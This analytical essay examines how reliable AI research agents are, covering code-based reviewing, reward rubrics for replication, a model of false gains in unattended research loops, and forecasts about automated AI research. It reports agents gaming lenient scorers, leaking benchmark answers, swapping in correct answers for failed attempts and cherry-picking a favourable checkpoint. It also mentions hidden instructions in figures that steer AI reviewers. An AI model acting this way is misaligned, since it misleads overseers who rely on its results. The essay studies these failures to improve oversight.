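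Reading the code worked much better. When the reviewers stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions, and within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

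The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Running code also helped sort good objections from bad ones. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Reviewing the text was therefore a decent way to find possible errors, but an author who accepted every major criticism would have abandoned a sound conclusion about as often as a false one.

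*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", and it found further types of failure when reviewers could inspect the files behind a paper. Reviewers that rely on the paper alone can also be manipulated. In *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) mentions published figures with hidden instructions that can steer AI reviewers.

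How much a rerun reveals depends on which part of the work the reviewer repeats. For the classifier, recalculating the average from saved scores takes seconds and would catch a single run reported as an average. Testing the saved model again takes perhaps a minute, and doing so with an evaluation function the reviewer wrote separately would catch a score measured on the training images. Retraining with new seeds takes hours but would reveal a lucky run. Simply restarting a script that generates an accuracy near 0.84 from random noise reveals little, because the script will produce a similar number every time.

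### Training agents to deal with failed runs

All the checks so far leave the agent unchanged, but Falck and colleagues, from the company Inherent, trained an agent on tasks where it had to run experiments properly. They took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science, and removed one results figure at a time. The agent had an hour and a share of one GPU to reproduce each missing figure with real experiments. They used 242 tasks for training and 68 for testing.

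The trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters, which is small for a current model. It plans the research and delegates all the coding to Codex with GPT-5.5. Another coding agent, which can open the files, read the full transcript and rerun the code, judges the result. It scores the work from 0 to 1 on five criteria: the figure's appearance, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, effort and integrity. The reward is the average of these scores.

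A language model writes a separate rubric for each task. In one published example, an agent gets no credit for effort if it finishes early on "an obviously broken artifact", such as a flat line at zero or a loss that is not a number, without trying to fix it. It gets full credit if it finds the fault and reruns the experiment. The paper prints three randomly chosen rubrics, and all three have a rule of this type. Some also give good marks for a result that contradicts the original paper, as long as the agent says so. Honest reporting is therefore better rewarded than it would be under a grader that checks only for a finished figure.

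However, the penalty for a broken run is modest. Effort is one of five scores, so a zero for effort removes at most a fifth of the total marks, although a broken figure will usually lose marks on other scores too.

Faraday became better at replication, beating both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. In one case, a network meant to learn precise timing failed to train. Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. When the GPT-5.5 agent had the same problem, it used the network's starting values and extra training objectives to steer the network towards the desired behaviour, then chose a favourable saved copy.

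That is the behaviour the rubric was meant to encourage, but the researchers picked this example from the tasks where Faraday had its largest lead. They didn't count how often any agent missed a failed run or reported a false result. On the training tasks, Faraday beat Claude on experimental depth, support for the claim and the look of the figure, but was only about level with it on integrity. The study is therefore good evidence that training can make an agent more thorough, but little evidence that training made Faraday more honest than the best existing models.

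The scores also come from the type of judge that Faraday trained against, so part of the gain may reflect what that judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these covered only cases where the judge had given Faraday a clear lead.

Changing only the instructions helped less. The researchers had Claude rewrite the GPT-5.5 agent's prompt 24 times, using the judge's comments on earlier attempts. In the final version, Claude told the agent to take every number in its write-up from the result files, and complained that agents submitted their work with 40 or more minutes unused. This version barely improved the average score.

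Training agents to replicate papers could also teach them to keep adjusting an experiment until the expected effect appears. One rubric gives full marks for effort to an agent that notices the expected curve is missing, changes the learning rate or the length of training, and tries again. This is sensible when the original result is known to be sound, but in new research an agent that does this will find effects that don't exist. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of papers would include results that don't replicate, and that agents would then have to learn to recognise and report them.

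### Bad experiments with good records

A number can be fully traceable and still not support the claim based on it. Agents in the 936-agent study plotted thousands of rate-limit errors and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger could link every point on that graph to a real output file. Comparing numbers also cannot detect when a paper mistakes the lack of a significant effect for proof of no effect. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% made this mistake.

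The classifier's misspelled option could get through nearly as easily if the script ignores options it doesn't recognise. The heartbeat is regular, the run finishes, MLflow has all the files, and a script inserts the correct accuracy into the paper. A second run gives about the same result, because it also uses the old schedule. To catch the error, someone has to work out what the new schedule should change, then compare the learning rates the two runs recorded at, say, step 5,000.

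Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three of three reviewers. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 10% will get past all three, and a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly do any better.

Maier reports that the agents in the large study shared blind spots because many of them ran on the same model families. Torres describes a protein design competition in which a team had one agent review the others. The reviews helped, but the reviewer shared some of the other agents' assumptions. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents, tries to choose reviewers from different model families.

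Mixing models may not be enough when reviewers see only the text. In the 936-agent study, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a simple test that used papers with scrambled words. Running code provides evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's impression of the text, but a model usually writes that code too. If the code takes its list of expected runs from the author's launcher, it will again report that 41 of 41 runs are complete.

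## What undetected failures do to an unattended research loop

In an unattended research loop, agents propose, run and judge experiments and build on the results, with no human checking each step. If one agent reports a false gain, other agents may base their next experiments on it. The harm depends mostly on how often this happens and whether the result is measured again.

### How many reported gains are real

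Suppose agents try many changes to the photograph classifier. Let *q* be the share of changes that truly help, *s* the chance that the loop reports a gain when a change helps, and *f* the chance that it reports a gain when the change is useless or the run failed. The share of reported gains that are real is

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

If *q* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.8, then 100 of every 1,000 changes help, and the loop reports 80 of them. The other 900 changes produce the false gains:

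| *f* | Real gains reported | False gains reported | Share of reported gains that are real | Chance that five in a row are all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 9 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 5% makes more than a third of the reported gains false, because useless changes outnumber helpful ones nine to one. The false share grows as the easy improvements run out. If only 2% of changes help and *f* is still 0.05, about three quarters of the reported gains are false.

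These values are made up, and none of the error rates measured for agents is the same quantity as *f*. A paper can fail an integrity check because of a wrong random seed even if its main gain is real, and an overlooked crash often hides a real gain instead of producing a false one.

Random variation between runs also increases *f*, even if every run works. Suppose a helpful change raises the classifier's average accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the agents accept any score above 0.82, useless changes pass 16% of the time, and only 41% of accepted changes are real improvements. A cut-off of 0.83 raises the share of real improvements to 80% but rejects some helpful changes. Averaging four runs per change and accepting any average above 0.825 raises the share to about 99%.

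Averaging four runs doesn't remove a fault that all four share. For example, if 3% of the useless changes also leak test images into the training set, the share of real gains drops back to about 78%.

### Five gains in a row

The last column of the table multiplies the share of real gains by itself five times. This assumes that each gain is false independently of the others and that one false gain invalidates the whole chain, and either assumption could be wrong.

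False gains often have a common cause, such as a faulty evaluation script. Suppose a faulty script makes every reported gain false in 36% of projects, and the other projects have no false gains. If all projects report equally many gains, 64% of reported gains are real, as in the table's middle row. But 64% of five-gain chains are also completely sound, compared with 11% if errors were independent. In the other 36% of chains, all five gains are false, which would happen in fewer than 1% of chains if errors were independent.

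A false gain can also be harmless. If the new learning-rate schedule makes no difference, the next change can still help. With 64% of gains real, a chain of five contains 3.2 real ones on average, so the classifier still improves. The chain model fits better when later work depends on the earlier result being true, as when agents design a family of schedules based on the supposed success of the first.

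Some false gains also cause the agents to reject real ones. If the loop has recorded a false accuracy of 0.84 as the score to beat, the agents will discard a later change that raises accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83. Rerunning the current best version alongside each candidate would prevent this.

### Loops that measure every candidate again

The calculation overstates the problem for a loop that measures its gains a second time. At *f* = 0.05, the loop reports 125 gains per 1,000 changes, so repeating only those runs takes 12.5% more runs. If the second measurement has the same error rates and is independent of the first, 64 real gains and only about two false ones pass, while 16 real gains fail and are lost. The share of real gains rises from 64% to 97%, and the chance that five in a row are real rises from 11% to 84%.

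Karpathy's AutoResearch suits this method well because its trials are short and, as Kirgis and colleagues note, scored automatically against a fixed objective. An agent running five-minute experiments can complete 96 in eight hours. With the error rates above, about 12 would look like gains, and the agent could repeat all 12 in an hour.

A crash does little harm to an unattended research loop if the agent notices it. The agent should record the attempt as "crashed" rather than "no improvement", because a run that fails for lack of memory gives no evidence about the idea it was meant to test.

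A second measurement helps much less if it shares the first one's fault. If half of the false gains come from a fault that both measurements share, only 73% of the surviving gains are real, and the chance that five in a row are all real falls to 21%.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a larger system that relies on repeated measurement. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 each work on a problem for up to an hour. The kernel, a part of the software that the agents can't edit, then runs each solution in a separate environment and scores it without using the agent's report. If a task has hidden data, the final result is a second score that no agent sees.

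Over six days in October 2026, the system improved on four published results in quantum information, at a model cost of about $180. One was a circuit that prepares an error-corrected quantum state with 44 gates in 6 layers. The best published circuits needed 44 gates in 8 layers or 45 gates in 7.

Ganesan's records allow a rough comparison with the model. Of 104 runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but 8 of those gains came wholly or partly from a faulty scorer that Ganesan later fixed. The other 31 gains, about 79%, didn't depend on a known fault. Multiplying as before would give a 32% chance that five gains in a row are sound, but the errors were far from independent, since five of the eight came from a single project, a search for planets around other stars.

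The loop was also not fully unattended, because Ganesan chose the problems and wrote and repaired the scorers for these runs. In the low-energy chip design task, some early simulations produced no output, and a script read the number of design-rule violations from the wrong stage. Ganesan writes that each of these mistakes would have put wrong numbers in the results if a person hadn't read the logs.

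### What the agents admitted in their notes

Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited a lenient scorer four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. An agent got its design down to "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by moving four of the adjustable numbers into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In the planet search, an agent noticed that the scorer set no limit on the credit for events in which a star dimmed only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

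In both cases, the agent described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. The first agent listed the loophole when asked about risks for a reviewer, and the second wrote its plan in its notebook. Ganesan calls reading the notebooks "a cheap detector". That seems right, but it would have missed the other two incidents, and in an unattended loop another agent would have to do the reading. Ganesan didn't search the transcripts systematically, so there may have been more than four incidents.

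Agents also reported faults that they could have ignored. Two found that a checking program supplied with their task crashed because Ganesan had left placeholders in it. Another noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical. Another found that one of Ganesan's routines returned "not a number" at a point that mattered for the problem, and documented a fix. The model above has no term for faults that agents report, since it includes only the errors they add.

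### A score that pointed the wrong way

A fixed verifier protects a loop only if it is correct, and when an unattended loop moves on to new questions, its agents have to write the verifier themselves. Ganesan tested this in three runs where agents received a written goal and did everything after that. An agent chose an open problem and wrote the verifier, and the kernel tested the verifier on cases with known answers. A second agent then tried to get it to accept invalid solutions. After the search, a third agent checked the best solution without seeing the verifier.

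These checks prevented one false discovery. In the first run, the agent relied on a recent paper that gave the record for a type of error-correcting code as 215 codewords. The auditing agent found a public code with 223. Without the audit, the loop could have rediscovered a published result and reported it as a new record.

In the second run, all of the checks missed a serious error. The task was to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record is 180. But the agent had entered the score range backwards:

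| Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| 186 (a standard design) | 1.0 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.364 |

In the checks, the verifier accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, including all 23 attempts to fool it. No check tested whether a better network got a higher score. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two scores for the record disagreed, but didn't find out why.

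The error did no damage because no agent found a valid network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the loop would have treated it as a worse result, and the report would have left it out because it covers only the highest-scoring solution. Ganesan had made the same mistake on the chip task and caught it before any agent started work, so people make this error too. The simple remedy is to have a program confirm, before the search starts, that a solution known to be better gets a higher score.

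### Good ideas that the loop records as failures

Repeating the measurements of reported gains does not recover the gains that a loop misses. In the example with *f* = 0.05, the loop misses 20 of the 100 helpful changes and records them among 875 negative results. Only 2.3% of those results are wrong, so the record of failed ideas looks very reliable, but finding the 20 missed changes would mean repeating nearly the whole search.

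Undetected failures make the loop more likely to miss real improvements. Suppose the loop reports a true gain 80% of the time when every run works. If one run in five fails, whether or not the change is good, and the agent records each failure as "no improvement", that rate falls to 64%. A line of research that needs five successive discoveries, each tried once, would then succeed 11% of the time instead of 33%. The agent that took an out-of-memory error as evidence that its method doesn't scale mistook a failed run for a negative result in the same way.

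The loss becomes permanent if agents avoid ideas that the record lists as failures. One lesson the Infinity Machine drew from its first 16 runs was not to repeat searches that earlier notes had already covered. That saves money if the notes are right. But in at least 10 of the 58 runs that matched their starting solution without improving on it, the agent had returned the solution essentially unchanged. Counting those runs as failed searches would overstate how thoroughly the agents had looked.

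In one of the quantum problems, the agents had to write a certain quantum state as a sum of as few simpler states as possible, and the best known answer was 12. In the first session they found nothing better, but two of the six agents had run no search at all, and one of those two had dismissed the task as an open research problem. Ganesan then replaced the list of suggested strategies, and in the next session an agent got the number down to 10. An unattended loop that counted the first session as a full search might well have abandoned the problem.

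### Questions without a cheap second measurement

The pessimistic version of the model is more realistic when there is no easy way to contradict a false result. The six-day projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no fixed score. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then rejected them after tests on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. They presented the negative results as findings, although the tests were too small to detect the effect reliably. With 200 test images, for example, the classifier's accuracy has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so a real gain of 0.03 would often go undetected.

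The time and money a run takes can have the same effect even if there is a good metric. A five-minute run is easy to repeat, but repeating Safdar and Saadeldin's longest job would have taken another six days. A laboratory is even less likely to retrain a large commercial model to check whether one of many changes helped.

### Whether unreliable reports would slow self-improving AI

If AI systems can do the research that leads to better AI systems, each improvement could help produce the next. People who expect this soon often call it recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. False results matter in such a loop because it would be long and later work would build on earlier results.

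Some people argue that unreliable reports will keep humans in the loop and slow it down, and the model gives this view some support. With *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, a chain of five gains has an even chance of being sound if *f* is about 1.3%. For the same chance, a chain of 50 requires an *f* of about 0.12%. Agents that take ten times as many dependent steps therefore need roughly a tenth of the error rate, or people have to check the work between steps.

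Those who disagree argue that checking takes little effort, that newer models make fewer errors, and that AI is already speeding up AI research. The main evidence for the speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

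According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

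METR's estimate rests largely on the scores of finished models, so the estimated doubling already includes the effect of any false results that misled Anthropic's researchers during the year. If agents' mistakes ruined most of the work built on them, AI could hardly have sped up the research this much.

The estimate depends heavily on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, where false gains are easiest to catch.

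People were also involved in the research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The doubling therefore shows what agents can do when people are there to catch some of their mistakes, and people may have caught the most damaging ones.

It also shows that research can progress quickly with people in the loop. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for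 experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

If researchers get ten times as much done, each result takes a tenth of the human time it used to, and that tenth has to include all human checking. Either people already check agents' work quite briefly, or the tenfold estimate is too high. Brief checks would support the view that checking takes little time, but they would also let more false results through.

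In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, and they name the METR assessment as the main reason. They define that milestone roughly as when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. A company would be unwise to make that choice if it couldn't trust the agents' results, so the forecast implies that agents, or the checks around them, will become much more reliable within about a year.

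Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". An explosion requires the extra research labour from more capable models to produce still better models. Davidson is mainly unsure whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will later limit this. False results would add to that shortage, because following up a false gain uses computing power. If they wasted a constant share of experiments, research would be slower but could still accelerate. They would be a real barrier only if the wasted share grew as the loop moved to questions that are harder to check.

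Such questions seem to remain a weakness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but one this large suggests that agents' work still needs a lot of checking.

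Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. An unattended loop would need to design its own evaluation whenever it took up a question for which nobody had yet written a verifier.

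The Infinity Machine can propose changes to its own instructions, which makes it a small test of self-improvement. When it added lessons from its early runs to those instructions, its average score on one set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, which is within the noise, and its score on another set stayed the same. The cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. All of the system's discoveries came from its original instructions, and Ganesan made the most useful changes to the software around the agents.
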